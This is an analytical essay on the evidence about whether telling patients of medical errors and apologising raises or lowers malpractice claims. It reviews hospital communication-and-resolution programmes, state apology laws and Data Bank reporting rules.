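### How few injured patients claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and checked which of those patients had filed malpractice claims. Its reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 of whom had filed claims. The share was about 1.5% when weighted to represent the whole state. Most of the claims the researchers found came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury, and the formula leaves those claims out.

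If 1.5% is roughly right, the break-even point is very low. A hospital that began telling every negligently injured patient would see more claims from them if more than about one in 65 claimed. The figure is four decades old and based on eight people, so it could easily be off by a factor of two, but doubling it would raise the break-even point only to 3%.

The Harvard result gives only the product of the second and third terms, but the effect of disclosure depends on the size of each. Perhaps 5% of injured patients learned of the error and 30% of those claimed. Or perhaps half learned of it and only 3% of those claimed, because their injuries were minor, they liked their doctor, or no lawyer would take the case. Both combinations come to 1.5%. If patients' inclination to claim stayed the same, telling everyone would multiply claims by 20 in the first case and double them in the second.

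Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007), in *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, modelled the effect of disclosure on litigation and concluded that forecasts of fewer or cheaper claims "do not withstand close scrutiny". They thought the more pressing question was how large the increase might be. The Harvard figures help explain this result, since 272 of the 280 negligently injured patients had not claimed. Even if disclosure had persuaded all 8 claimants to drop their cases, new claims from only 3% of the other 272 would have replaced them.

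A simulation like this has to assume how patients react to being told of an error, and in 2007 there was little evidence on which to base that assumption. Helmchen, Richards and McDonald (2010), in *How does routine disclosure of medical error affect patients' propensity to sue*, asked members of the public how they would react. More than a quarter of respondents said they would sue after learning of a medical error. Those who were confident that their physicians would disclose errors were less likely to say they would sue and more likely to say they would recommend the provider.

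A quarter is far above any break-even point that the Harvard study could support. But it is a poor forecast, because saying "I would sue" in a survey is easy, whereas suing means finding a lawyer who will take the case and waiting a long time. The finding about confidence is more relevant to disclosure, since it concerns what might lower the third term. However, it compares different people, and respondents who trust doctors to be honest may be trusting people who would rarely sue anybody. A hospital also can't produce that trust just by announcing an error.

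The argument that disclosure reduces claims is based mostly on research into why patients sue. Its proponents, as Kachalia and colleagues describe them, believe that injured patients mainly want the facts, a sincere apology, a commitment to prevent a recurrence and fair compensation. They cite a 1994 study in *The Lancet* of patients and relatives who were already taking legal action, and surveys in which patients were more inclined to sue when they sensed that someone was hiding something.

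This research provides evidence about only the third term. People who are suing already know or suspect that something went wrong, and they can explain how evasiveness made them angry. Such a study leaves out patients who didn't sue because silence kept them from learning they had a reason to. Concealment may therefore provoke many of the lawsuits that occur and still prevent a larger number.

### The University of Michigan

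The best-known test of these predictions took place in the University of Michigan's large health system. Before 2001, it usually sent new claims to a defence lawyer. From July 2001, it investigated claims itself. It admitted fault and offered compensation if it found an error, and otherwise explained its reasons and defended the case. By February 2003, it had linked this process to its patient-safety work, so that staff reports and patients' complaints could also start an investigation. Its approach became the model for communication-and-resolution programmes elsewhere.

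Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before July 2001 with claims after February 2003. They counted each hospital discharge or outpatient visit as an encounter.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Claims that did not | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Average monthly liability cost per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

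The median time to resolve a claim also fell, from 1.36 years before July 2001 to 0.95 years afterward. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and average legal expenses fell by about 61%.

Lawsuits accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall in costs and just over half of the fall in claims. The drop in claims that never reached court and the change in their cost were both small enough to be due to chance. Early settlement may have kept some disputes out of court, but it can't explain why total claims fell. The study also counted requests for compensation that began with the hospital's own disclosure, so claims should have risen if many newly informed patients had asked for money, but they did not.

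But the study did not record how many patients the hospital told. It also could not separate claims that patients started from claims prompted by disclosure, or reliably determine how many lawsuits followed a disclosure. Without these figures, the second term of the formula is unknown. If the hospital went from telling few patients to telling nearly all of them, the fall in claims is remarkable and contradicts the simulation. If it mostly became more honest with people who had already complained, the fall in claims does not test the simulation's prediction.

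The number of incidents that staff and others reported to risk management grew from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. These figures count reports to risk management, not disclosures to patients, and an "incident" could be any concern, including one where nobody was hurt. Meanwhile, the number of patients who received compensation fell from about 53 a year to 32. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that readers may take this drop as a sign that some errors were not disclosed. They also suggest other explanations: fewer injuries, patients content with an honest account and an apology, and the hospital's refusal to settle weak claims.

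The study also had no comparison hospital, so background trends could account for the decline in claims. In 1994 Michigan capped damages for pain and suffering, required six months' notice before a suit and tightened the rules on expert witnesses. Those changes are unlikely to explain a decline that began in 2001, because the university's claim rate had been flat from 1995 until then. The general fall in malpractice claims across the state between 2000 and 2007 is a more plausible alternative explanation, because it coincides almost exactly with the programme.

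Kachalia and colleagues compared the results with the health system's own actuarial forecast, in which the claim rate stayed roughly level through 2008. The actual rate was more than 25% lower, and costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below the forecast. This is some evidence that the fall was not just part of a statewide decline, but a forecast based on the hospital's earlier experience would not necessarily have accounted for such a decline. Several of the researchers worked for the health system, one of them in its risk management department. Kachalia and colleagues concluded only that a hospital can disclose errors and offer compensation without its liability costs rising. The data support that conclusion for Michigan, but they don't show how much of the decline the programme caused.

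Before Michigan, the only organisation with a comprehensive programme of this kind to have published its results was a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. Over nine years, the hospital moved from the top quarter of its peer group in malpractice payments to the bottom quarter. Its circumstances were even less typical than Michigan's, because it treats mainly veterans and a federal statute governs claims against it.

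### The Massachusetts hospitals

Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, Baystate Medical Center in Springfield and smaller community hospitals in Massachusetts used a protocol called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution) for every adverse event, according to HealthExec's *'Sorry' doesn't mean they'll sue*. In *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) used staff records and clinician surveys to follow individual cases from 2013 to 2015. There were 989 events, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*, and only 5% led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit.

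That 5% is below the 6% in the illustration, but it doesn't show that disclosure is safe, because 91% of the 989 events did not meet the programme's criteria for compensation. Most of these patients had a complication that the hospital did not consider its fault, and one would expect few of them to claim. The formula requires the claim rate among patients told of an actual error, which could be high even though the overall rate is low. If, for example, all of the roughly 50 claims had come from the roughly 90 eligible events, more than half of those patients would have claimed. The true share is probably much lower, since patients also claim over injuries that a hospital considers blameless. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many patients would have claimed without disclosure.

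When the programme paid, the median payment was $75,000. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who led the study, compared this with a national median of about $225,000 in 2015 for plaintiffs who won malpractice lawsuits. The gap probably exaggerates the saving, because patients with severe injuries are the most likely to pursue a lawsuit to the end and would receive more money under either arrangement.

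*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with trends at similar hospitals that had none. After the programme began, trends in new claims and defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals. Other outcomes, including the time taken to resolve claims, did not change significantly, and no hospital's trends worsened. On its patient-safety site, AHRQ called the study the most robust analysis so far in favour of these programmes.

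LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) disputed nearly all of this in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*. They had no access to the original data, so they worked from the estimates in the 2018 paper's appendix. They had studied a similar programme at a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and they do not oppose disclosure. They say that good evidence for such programmes exists elsewhere.

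LeCraw and colleagues first object to how the 2018 paper used its comparison hospitals. At one of the two academic centres, the trend in defence costs became steeper downwards by 0.131 after the programme began. This is more than twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 0.056, so it is statistically significant by the usual convention. At the comparison hospitals, the trend became steeper downwards by 0.058, with a standard error of 0.030, which narrowly misses the same threshold. LeCraw and colleagues argue that the 2018 paper in effect treated this second change as zero and attributed all of the first to the programme.

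The right procedure is to subtract one change from the other, which leaves a difference of 0.073 with a standard error of 0.064. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. LeCraw and colleagues repeated the test for six outcomes at that centre, and none of the differences was significant. The table below shows four of these outcomes. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect on the trend.

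| Outcome | Change in trend with the programme | Change in trend at comparison hospitals | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | −0.043 | +0.002 | 0.15 |
| Defence costs | −0.131 | −0.058 | 0.25 |
| Compensation costs | −0.035 | −0.029 | 0.93 |
| Total costs | −0.046 | −0.032 | 0.82 |

A second objection is that the comparison hospitals were a poor match. Before the programme started, compensation costs were falling at the academic centre but flat at the comparison hospitals, so they might well have continued to diverge without the programme.

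The third objection matters most for the fear of claims. The 2018 paper concentrated on trends, or how fast claims and costs rose or fell. LeCraw and colleagues also looked at their levels and found that both jumped sharply at the academic centre as soon as the programme began. They estimated that compensation costs immediately tripled relative to the comparison hospitals, and stayed at least twice as high as they would otherwise have been throughout the four and a half years studied. After such a jump, the hospital could still be worse off even if claims and costs then fell.

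The formula predicts a jump in claims when a hospital starts telling patients about errors it used to keep quiet. Patients who would never have known now ask for money, or the hospital offers it unasked, as the programme promises. Part of the jump could also be due to timing, if the hospital paid in the first year for injuries that would otherwise have taken several years to settle. The published estimates can't separate these explanations.

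The size of the jump is also uncertain. LeCraw and colleagues measured it against a projection of the earlier trend, and compensation costs at this centre had been falling steeply. Costs rarely keep falling that fast for years, so some of the apparent damage may be a decline that was about to end anyway. LeCraw and colleagues also had to make what they call "informed guesses" about the margins of error.

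Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and two colleagues, who had all co-written the 2018 paper, argued in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023) that the alternative method was wrong for the questions they had studied and produced inaccurate results. LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz answered in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023). They appreciated the other side's statement that the 2018 paper was never meant as a causal analysis, but objected that an agreement over the use of the data prevents outsiders from checking it.

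If LeCraw and colleagues report that concession fairly, it settles part of the dispute, because a study that was not designed to measure cause and effect should not be quoted as proof that disclosure reduces claims. Whether the Massachusetts programmes raised costs in their first years will remain open until someone without a stake in the answer can analyse the original records.

### Which hospitals these were

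The hospitals in these programmes volunteered, and were probably the ones best able to run them. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*, sought to explain why the two Massachusetts systems had succeeded where other organisations had struggled. The 2017 study found that the Massachusetts hospitals followed their protocol well, so its reassuring conclusion about costs applies only to hospitals that keep their promise to offer compensation.

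That condition matters because using only part of a programme could be worse for a hospital than having none. If staff tell a patient about an error and the hospital's insurer then declines to make an offer, the patient knows about the error, may have an admission to use in court, and has a new reason to be angry. The Michigan paper says that its results do not necessarily apply to providers who disclose without offering money. The evidence from these programmes therefore doesn't show whether a doctor can safely disclose an error in a hospital that has no plan to compensate patients.

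A communication-and-resolution programme might also reduce claims if hospitals that investigate their errors openly go on to injure fewer people. Advocates consider this the main purpose. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (2025) that investigations free from the delays of litigation are more likely to uncover safety risks, including clinicians who behave unprofessionally. The argument is plausible, but experts cautioned in Fierce Healthcare's coverage of the 2018 study, *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*, that nobody had yet firmly linked the programmes to safer care.

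### Who bears the cost

All of these studies measure costs to hospitals, but a clinician deciding whether to disclose an error has different worries. At Michigan, the university's medical school employed nearly all the doctors, and the health system insured them through a company it had set up. The university generally paid patients in its own name, so individual clinicians seldom appeared in the National Practitioner Data Bank, although the university kept a full claims history for each of them.

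This arrangement leaves a clinician with much less to lose from a settlement, because the institution pays and is usually the party named on the record. A patient could still sue a Michigan doctor individually before a jury, but the fall in lawsuits made that less likely. The study counted each injury once, however many clinicians the claim named, so it does not directly measure an individual clinician's risk.

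Kachalia and colleagues warned that physicians might be less willing to settle under programmes that don't take responsibility in this way. A surgeon in a small private practice, with an outside insurer and no institution to absorb the payment, would be named in it herself. If she admits an error on the strength of the Michigan results, she is relying on evidence from doctors with much better protection than she has. The success of these programmes is also only weak evidence that fear of liability was never a real obstacle, because they changed clinicians' liability as well as how openly errors were disclosed.

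### What patients say about the programmes

Lower costs would be a poor reason to favour these programmes if they came from patients accepting less than they were owed. UNSW's *Patients who suffer medical injury want to be heard* summarises interviews that Jennifer Moore, Marie Bismark and Michelle Mello conducted with 40 people about programmes at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and Baystate. Of the 30 who were patients or relatives, 18 described a positive experience overall and continued to receive care at the hospital. The other 12 did not, even though these hospitals have some of the more established programmes in the country.

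Patients wanted clinicians, especially the doctor who had made the error, to listen to them, and Moore warned that listening might take a very long time. They also wanted to know what the hospital was doing to protect future patients, but hospitals rarely told them. So a programme can disclose an error and compensate the patient without explaining how it will protect others, which is thought to be one of the things injured people want most.

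Thirty-five of the 40 participants thought it helpful to include the patient's lawyer, who could judge whether an offer was fair and whose presence helped families trust the hospital. This suggests that a lawyer's involvement need not be the start of a lawsuit. It also addresses a reasonable concern about these programmes, that the hospital investigates itself, decides whether it was at fault and sets the compensation. At Michigan, many patients' lawyers began charging by the hour in cases where the hospital had admitted an error, which is usually cheaper for the patient than a contingency fee.

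Some patients with a good claim do not want money. Florence LeCraw, the lead author of the 2023 critique, said in Intercare's article *Can communication and resolution programs prevent ED malpractice lawsuits* that about 60% of one group of patients had lawyers and "still didn't want money". According to the article, an apology alone had resolved 43% of the cases that involved an error. That figure needs better support than an article on an insurance company's website. If it is roughly right, it counts against the assumption that every patient who learns of an error will make a claim. It would not show that these patients were well served, since some may have underestimated the later costs of their injury.

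### Results since 2024

Recent publications have added little new data on claims. A 2024 rapid review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, found five studies of communication-and-resolution programmes. Four examined claims, and three of those reported a reduction in claims, lower costs and faster handling. Counting the older studies again does not strengthen their results, and the review's definition of a programme includes apology laws, which work quite differently.

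The data most needed to answer this question are still missing. In *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025), a working group from healthcare organisations that run programmes for responding to harm says that hospitals implement them inconsistently and calls for standard measures of what hospitals do. One obstacle, it says, is that clinicians and hospitals worry about the legal and reputational risk of being measured. A hospital that recorded how many injured patients it had told would also have a record of how many it had not told, which a plaintiff's lawyer might ask to see.

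Evan Benjamin, who co-authored the 2018 study, and Thomas Gallagher, who surveyed physicians about what they would disclose, published the editorial *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* in March 2026. They write that 25 years of effort have shown how hard it is to make telling the truth a reliable practice. They point out that most harm comes from failures of teams and systems rather than from one person, and that people involved in such a failure tend to minimise it and hope it will go away.

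## State apology laws and what they changed

An apology law applies across a state, so it also covers physicians in solo practice, who have no institution to share the blame, whereas a communication-and-resolution programme helps only clinicians whose hospital adopts one. Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986, and Texas passed the second in 1999. By 2020, 39 states had one, according to Fields, Mello and Kachalia in *Apology laws and malpractice liability* (2020).

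Legislators reasoned that doctors want to apologise but fear that the apology will be used against them in court, and that patients sue partly because they are angry at not getting one. They expected that if the law kept apologies out of evidence, doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. McMichael (2018), in *The Failure of “Sorry”*, notes that states justified the laws almost entirely on the grounds that they would reduce lawsuits and speed up settlements. Fields and colleagues agree that lawmakers mainly wanted to dissuade patients from suing, although the laws might also make doctors more candid. The main studies of these laws therefore measured lawsuits and payments.

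### What the statutes keep out

Without an apology law, even expressing sympathy carries some legal risk. The committee that drafted Tennessee's rule thought a court might well treat "I am sorry that you have suffered so much" as an admission. In 1992 a Vermont court allowed a patient to use a physician's apology as evidence.

Virginia's partial apology law makes apologies and expressions of sympathy inadmissible as evidence of an admission of liability, but expressly leaves a "statement of fault" admissible. If a doctor told a patient, "I'm sorry, I gave you ten times the dose," a Virginia judge would probably exclude "I'm sorry", which proves very little, and admit "I gave you ten times the dose", which is evidence of breach.

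Georgia's apology law covers admissions of "mistake" or "error" as well as expressions of sympathy. If a doctor apologizes and explains the error in the same sentence, a Georgia judge should exclude the whole sentence, although the patient's lawyer could argue that the explanation only states a fact. Fields and colleagues list explanations separately from admissions of fault, and only a minority of states protect either. In most states, a doctor who wants to be sure of protection therefore has to stop after "I'm sorry this happened".

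Many doctors already avoid the word "error" when they talk to patients, as did about half of those asked about the insulin overdose in Gallagher's study. A partial apology law makes it safer to express sympathy but no safer to admit an error. Relias Media's *Evidence Shows Apology Laws Are Largely Ineffective* quotes medical researchers who think this is probably why the laws have not reduced malpractice rates.

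Even a full apology law keeps only the apology out of evidence. It doesn't affect the medical record, the label on the syringe or the blood test. In a deposition, the patient's lawyer can still ask the doctor under oath what dose the patient received. The patient also still knows about the error and can look for other proof of it.

An apology law may not cover everything a clinician says about an error. Ohio's statute applies only to statements made to the patient, a relative or a representative, so similar wording would not cover Kimberly Hiatt's admission to the staff around her. The Ohio statute also applies only to civil actions brought by the alleged victim, so by its terms it offers no protection before a licensing board.

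### Stewart v. Vivian

Ohio's 2004 law excludes statements "expressing apology, sympathy, commiseration, condolence, compassion, or a general sense of benevolence", but does not define "apology". Doctors could not be sure whether that word covered an admission of fault until the state's supreme court ruled on the question in *Stewart v. Vivian* (2017).

In February 2010 Dr Rodney Vivian admitted Michelle Stewart to a psychiatric unit after a suicide attempt and ordered staff to check on her every 15 minutes. Her husband found her unconscious the next evening after a second attempt, and she died four days later. While she was on life support, Vivian spoke to her family in her room.

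The witnesses disagreed about what Vivian told the family. Stewart's sister testified that he asked them what they thought had happened, then said Stewart had told him she would keep trying. Stewart's husband remembered Vivian calling it a terrible situation and adding that Stewart had just told him she still wanted to be dead. Vivian testified that he had said he was sorry. But in an earlier deposition he had said he didn't remember his words, and the trial judge found the deposition more credible.

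None of these versions contains an admission of fault. The family presumably wanted the jury to hear the remarks because they suggested that Vivian knew the patient might try again. The judge excluded them as an "attempt at commiseration." The jury found that Vivian had not been negligent.

Ohio's appeal courts had by then disagreed about whether the statute protected admissions of fault. In 2011 one held that it protected only "pure" apologies, reasoning that the other words in the list, such as sympathy and condolence, imply no fault, and that legislators could have explicitly included admissions of liability if they had wanted to protect them. In Stewart's case a different appeal court studied the law's history and decided that it covered admissions too. The supreme court reached the same result but thought the history irrelevant, relying instead on a dictionary definition of an apology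 as an admission of a wrong accompanied by regret. All seven justices accepted that a protected apology may include an acknowledgement that care fell below the standard.

The justices split five to two on whether Vivian had apologised at all. Chief Justice O'Connor, dissenting on this point, found neither regret nor sympathy in what the witnesses reported. She argued that protection must depend on what the doctor said, because otherwise a doctor could keep any statement out of court by claiming that he had meant to console. The majority upheld the exclusion without explaining which of the remarks expressed regret.

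The ruling protects Ohio doctors more than most people would have guessed from the statute, but it came too late for those who had already kept quiet. A doctor deciding what to say to a family needs to know in advance what a judge will exclude from evidence, and two Ohio appeal courts could not agree on that after years of argument.

Researchers also have difficulty telling partial apology laws from full ones. Connecticut's statute uses almost the same list of words as Ohio's but includes "fault". In *Does Sorry Work?*, Ho and Liu (2011) reasonably classed Ohio's law as partial, but six years later the court gave it the effect of a full one. Ho and Liu counted five states with full laws, while other researchers counted eight.

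### Payments before and after the laws

Economists have mostly used difference-in-differences to study apology laws. Suppose the average malpractice payment falls from $300,000 to $270,000 in a state that passes a law, and from $300,000 to $290,000 over the same years in a state that doesn't. The first state's payments fell by $30,000, but $10,000 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining $20,000. LeCraw and colleagues made the same calculation for the Massachusetts hospitals. The method works only if payments in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law.

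Ho and Liu applied this method to 225,319 payments in the National Practitioner Data Bank for injuries from 1991 to 2007. They give some reasons to trust the assumption of parallel movement. Activists, rather than a change in litigation, seem to have prompted the laws, although Ho and Liu admit the evidence for this is anecdotal. The effects also disappeared when they pretended that each state had passed its law three years early, or assigned imaginary laws to states at random.

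They first found that the number of paid claims rose by 14–15% in states that passed an apology law, and total payments rose by 20–27%. These increases could occur even if patients filed no more claims than before, because if a law makes claims settle faster, more of them appear in the data. The Data Bank records a claim only after somebody has paid it, which took 3.86 years on average, so a claim over an injury in 2006 would appear in data from 2009 only if it settled quickly.

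Ho and Liu tested whether apology laws led to more malpractice claims or sped up settlement by comparing states that had passed laws before 2002 with states that had never passed one. If the laws had produced extra claims, the increase should also have appeared among old injuries, where nearly all claims had had time to settle. Instead, the increase was close to zero for the oldest injuries and grew as they added more recent ones. Claims for insignificant injuries, which settle quickly, fell by about 17–18%. Ho and Liu concluded that the laws sped up settlement and that in the long run the number of claims stayed the same or fell.

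The test on old injuries provides weak evidence about the long run. Only four states had passed laws before 2002, and Massachusetts can't be compared before and after its law because the law was already in force when the data began. For injuries before 2001, the estimate seems to depend on just three state-years (Texas in 1999 and 2000, and California in 2000). The fall in minor claims is better evidence because it draws on more states.

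Ho and Liu found that apology laws had the largest benefits in the most serious cases. A claim for a major permanent injury or a death was 19% more likely to settle in any given year when an apology law was in force. Payments for such claims were 14–17% lower, or roughly $55,000 to $73,000 less per claim. The laws had almost no detectable effect on malpractice insurance premiums. Ho and Liu suggest this may be because regulation makes premiums slow to respond.

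In a second study of the same register, *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu estimated that the laws reduced the average payment by $32,342, or 12.8%. According to McMichael's summary, the reduction was about $125,000 in obstetrics and $45,000 in anaesthesia. Ho and Liu present the overall figure as the value of apologising to a patient, but the register does not record whether anyone apologised. They assumed that doctors apologise more when doing so carries less legal risk.

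Payments could have fallen even if that assumption is wrong. Some doctors apologised before the laws existed, and their patients could use the apology to bargain for more money. Once a law barred that evidence, the same apology would give patients less leverage in a settlement. Ho and Liu acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the effect of an apology on the patient's feelings, so payments may have fallen because patients were soothed or because their cases were weaker.

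### When the apology is news to the patient

Ho and Liu also built a mathematical model of a patient deciding whether to make a claim. In the simplest version, the patient and the doctor know equally well what went wrong, and an apology affects the decision in three ways:

Change in the chance of a claim = value of the apology as evidence + better prospect of settling − greater reluctance to sue

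The first term is positive because an admission helps the patient win the case. The second is positive because a patient who expects to settle can start a claim with less fear of an expensive trial. The third reflects how much harder it is to sue someone who has apologised. An apology law sets the first term to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. In this version of the model, doctors apologise more often after the law passes, and patients sue less often.

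An apology also tells a patient who didn't know about the error that one occurred. This raises the share of injured patients who learn of an error, the second term of the claims formula, and the statute does nothing to offset that increase. When Ho and Liu allow for patients who know less than their doctors, their model no longer predicts whether the law will reduce or increase claims. They also point out that a law could make apologies less convincing. Patients may take an apology as a sign of good intentions partly because it is risky for the doctor, and the law removes some of that risk.

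McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *“Sorry” Is Never Enough*, tried to test whether what patients know matters. They obtained the records of a large national insurer that covered about 90% of the physicians in one specialty from 2004 to 2011. They could not name the insurer or the specialty for confidentiality reasons. Unlike the Data Bank, these records included claims that ended without a payment, which are more than half of all claims.

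Some physicians in this specialty perform surgery, and others mainly see patients in an office. McMichael and colleagues assumed that surgical patients can usually trace an injury to the operation, so they learn little from an apology. Patients who have seen a doctor many times over several years may never work out what caused the harm. If apologies increase claims by informing patients, the increase should appear among the non-surgeons.

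| | Surgeons | Non-surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing a lawsuit | No substantial change | Rose to almost one and a half times the national average |
| Average payment to resolve a claim | No substantial change | Increased |

Between 2004 and 2011, 20 states passed partial apology laws, four passed full ones and Illinois repealed its law, according to *Sorry is Never Enough* (2016), a working paper by McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi. The later published analysis concentrated on partial laws. Advisory Board (2019), a healthcare research firm, reports that claims against non-surgeons in states with apology laws were 46% more likely to become lawsuits.

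McMichael and colleagues conclude that apology laws increase liability overall. They think doctors who apologised alerted patients to malpractice they would not otherwise have discovered. They advise doctors to apologise only as part of a disclosure programme, and in a separate article McMichael advises against apologising without training. This is sensible advice for avoiding lawsuits, but it is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's instruction to give patients the facts regardless of liability.

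The two groups of researchers disagree partly because they studied different claims. Ho and Liu looked at paid claims in all specialties, while McMichael and colleagues looked at all claims, paid or not, in a single specialty. The insurer's records used by McMichael and colleagues are better suited to counting lawsuits, because Ho and Liu's register of payments leaves out every claim that failed. But outside researchers can't tell how typical the unnamed specialty is, or easily repeat the analysis.

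Comparing surgeons with non-surgeons is also a rough way to measure what patients know. Some surgical patients learn of an error only if the surgeon tells them, as with the internal injury in Gallagher's survey. Surgeons differ from office-based colleagues in many other ways that could affect lawsuits.

The pattern of claims only partly fits the explanation that apologies reveal hidden errors. If they did, patients who would never have claimed should now do so, and total claims should rise. But McMichael reports that for non-surgeons the chance of a claim without a lawsuit fell while the chance of a lawsuit rose, and he writes that the laws "push people into the courtroom". At least some of the extra lawsuits may therefore have replaced claims that would otherwise have ended out of court, rather than coming from patients who learned of an error through an apology.

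### Heart attacks and defensive medicine

If apology laws made physicians feel safer, they might treat patients differently. Doctors who fear lawsuits may practice defensive medicine, ordering tests or procedures mainly to protect themselves. McMichael looked for a change in this practice in 1.6 million hospital stays by heart-attack patients between 1999 and 2011, about a quarter of all heart attacks in the country during that period.

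McMichael found no change in the kinds of treatment patients received after a state passed an apology law. In the same population, caps on damages for pain and suffering had reduced the use of more intensive treatments. Patients in states with apology laws stayed in hospital longer, which he interprets as a sign of more defensive medicine. He also found some evidence that their risk of dying increased.

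The lack of any change in treatment suggests that the laws did little to reassure cardiologists, which fits with surveys showing that physicians worry about malpractice even in states where the risk is low. It is harder to believe that the laws caused the longer stays and extra deaths. For an apology law to affect survival after a heart attack, it would have to increase lawsuits, and those lawsuits would have to change how doctors practise in a way that harms patients. It's at least as likely that hospitals in the adopting states were changing in some other way. If so, the same problem could affect other studies that compare these states.

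### More lawsuits could mean more honesty

Ho and Liu counted payments, and McMichael and colleagues counted claims, lawsuits and payments. Neither group observed what doctors told patients. Their results can therefore show whether the laws did what legislators wanted, but not whether doctors became more open. Ho and Liu wrote in 2011 that they knew of no comprehensive set of malpractice cases that recorded apologies.

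An increase in lawsuits is a failure by the legislators' standard. But if McMichael and colleagues are right about the cause, the laws removed some of the fear of being quoted in court, and so some doctors revealed errors they would previously have hidden. Patients with good claims would then have received money they would otherwise have missed.

Other explanations fit parts of the same evidence, and each implies something different about disclosure:

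| Why lawsuits rose | What would happen to disclosure | What else would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors revealed errors that patients had not noticed | More patients would learn that an error had occurred | More claims in total, mainly over hidden errors |
| Doctors expressed sympathy but explained nothing | More patients would hear "sorry", but no more would learn of an error | More suits by patients who thought the apology evasive |
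| Patients lost an apology they could have used to bargain | No change | More suits, but fewer claims settled without one |
| The adopting states were changing in other ways | No change | Similar increases before the laws took effect or in fields they did not cover |

Larger payments for non-surgeons support the first explanation, since patients who discover a real error should have stronger claims. If the laws had only deprived patients of evidence, payments should have fallen. But the first explanation does not account for the shift in claims from informal settlement to court, which the loss of bargaining power would explain.

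Most of the laws are partial, which makes both explanations less convincing. A partial law gives doctors no new protection for revealing an error, and the expressions of sympathy it excludes from evidence were never much use in a negotiation. Doctors may have thought the law protected more than it did, or patients may have become suspicious when a doctor who had said nothing before apologised. McMichael favours a version of the second possibility, in which untrained doctors give apologies that reveal malpractice without calming the patient.

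Full laws protect the admission itself, so they would be a better test of whether legal protection leads clinicians to admit errors. Ho and Liu compared full and partial laws and found no difference in the number of claims or in total payments. But the full group had only five states, and there was some doubt about which states belonged in it, so they could easily have missed a difference.

Better data would cover what patients were told as well as whether they filed a claim. Reviewers could identify harmful errors from medical charts, as the Harvard researchers did, and interviewers could ask the injured patients what anyone had told them. Doing this before and after a state changed its law, with other states for comparison, would show whether disclosure increased. Linking the interviews to later claims would show whether the patients who learned of the error from their doctor were the ones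 who sued.

Researchers could answer part of the question more cheaply from existing records. The insurer's files contained "incidents", in which a physician reported possible malpractice although no patient had asked for money. McMichael and colleagues excluded these because physicians reported them voluntarily. A report to an insurer is not disclosure to a patient, but the files might show whether the physician had spoken to the family. Lawyers also commonly ask plaintiffs under oath when and how they first suspected an error. If the laws worked by informing patients, more plaintiffs should say their doctor told them.

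Ho and Liu cite a 2003 survey of hospital risk managers in which 92% said they would respond to a mistake with an explanation, 68% would include an apology, and 33% would accept responsibility. If apology laws encourage disclosure, the share who would accept responsibility should have the most room to rise, and it should rise most in states with full apology laws.

A hospital can also admit fault without the protection of an apology law. Michigan did not pass one until 2011, about ten years after the University of Michigan's health system began its disclosure programme.

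## Licensing boards, permanent records and duties to disclose

Even if an insurer pays the settlement and an apology law keeps a doctor's words from a jury, a clinician who admits an error can still lose a licence or gain a permanent entry in a federal register. In very rare cases, a prosecutor files charges. Some legislators have tried the opposite approach and penalized failure to disclose errors.

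### How a payment becomes a record

Congress provided for the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) in a law of 1986, largely so that doctors with a bad record in one state could not hide it by moving to another. Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient and tells him about it the next morning, and the hospital agrees that he should have some money. The payment reaches the register in four steps:

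1. The patient or his lawyer demands money in writing and names the surgeon, or describes her clearly enough to identify her.
2. Her insurer pays, or the hospital does if it insures itself.
3. Whoever paid must report the payment to the NPDB within 30 days and send a copy to the state licensing board.
4. A hospital that is deciding whether to let the surgeon treat patients there can read the report, as Expert Institute's *The National Practitioner Data Bank* explains. The surgeon can read it too, but the public can't.

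Whether the surgeon was careless makes no difference, as NPDB's *Medical Malpractice Payment Reporting* confirms. What matters is who paid, who asked, and whether they asked on paper:

| Form of payment | Report to the Data Bank? |
|---|---|
| The insurer pays after a letter that names the surgeon | Yes |
| The same, but the settlement is confidential | Yes |
| The same, but under a state scheme for settling out of court | Yes |
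| The insurer pays after the patient asks for money in conversation | No |
| The hospital pays a claim that identifies no clinician | No |
| The surgeon pays from her own money | No |
| The surgeon refunds her fee after a written demand, and her insurer reimburses her | Yes |

Oregon and Massachusetts passed laws to encourage hospitals to disclose errors, apologise and offer compensation. According to Relias Media's *Written demand for payment is determining factor*, the federal health department ruled in May 2014 that insurers must still report payments under these schemes if the patient had made a written demand. The department objected that Oregon's law was "explicitly designed to avoid" such reports.

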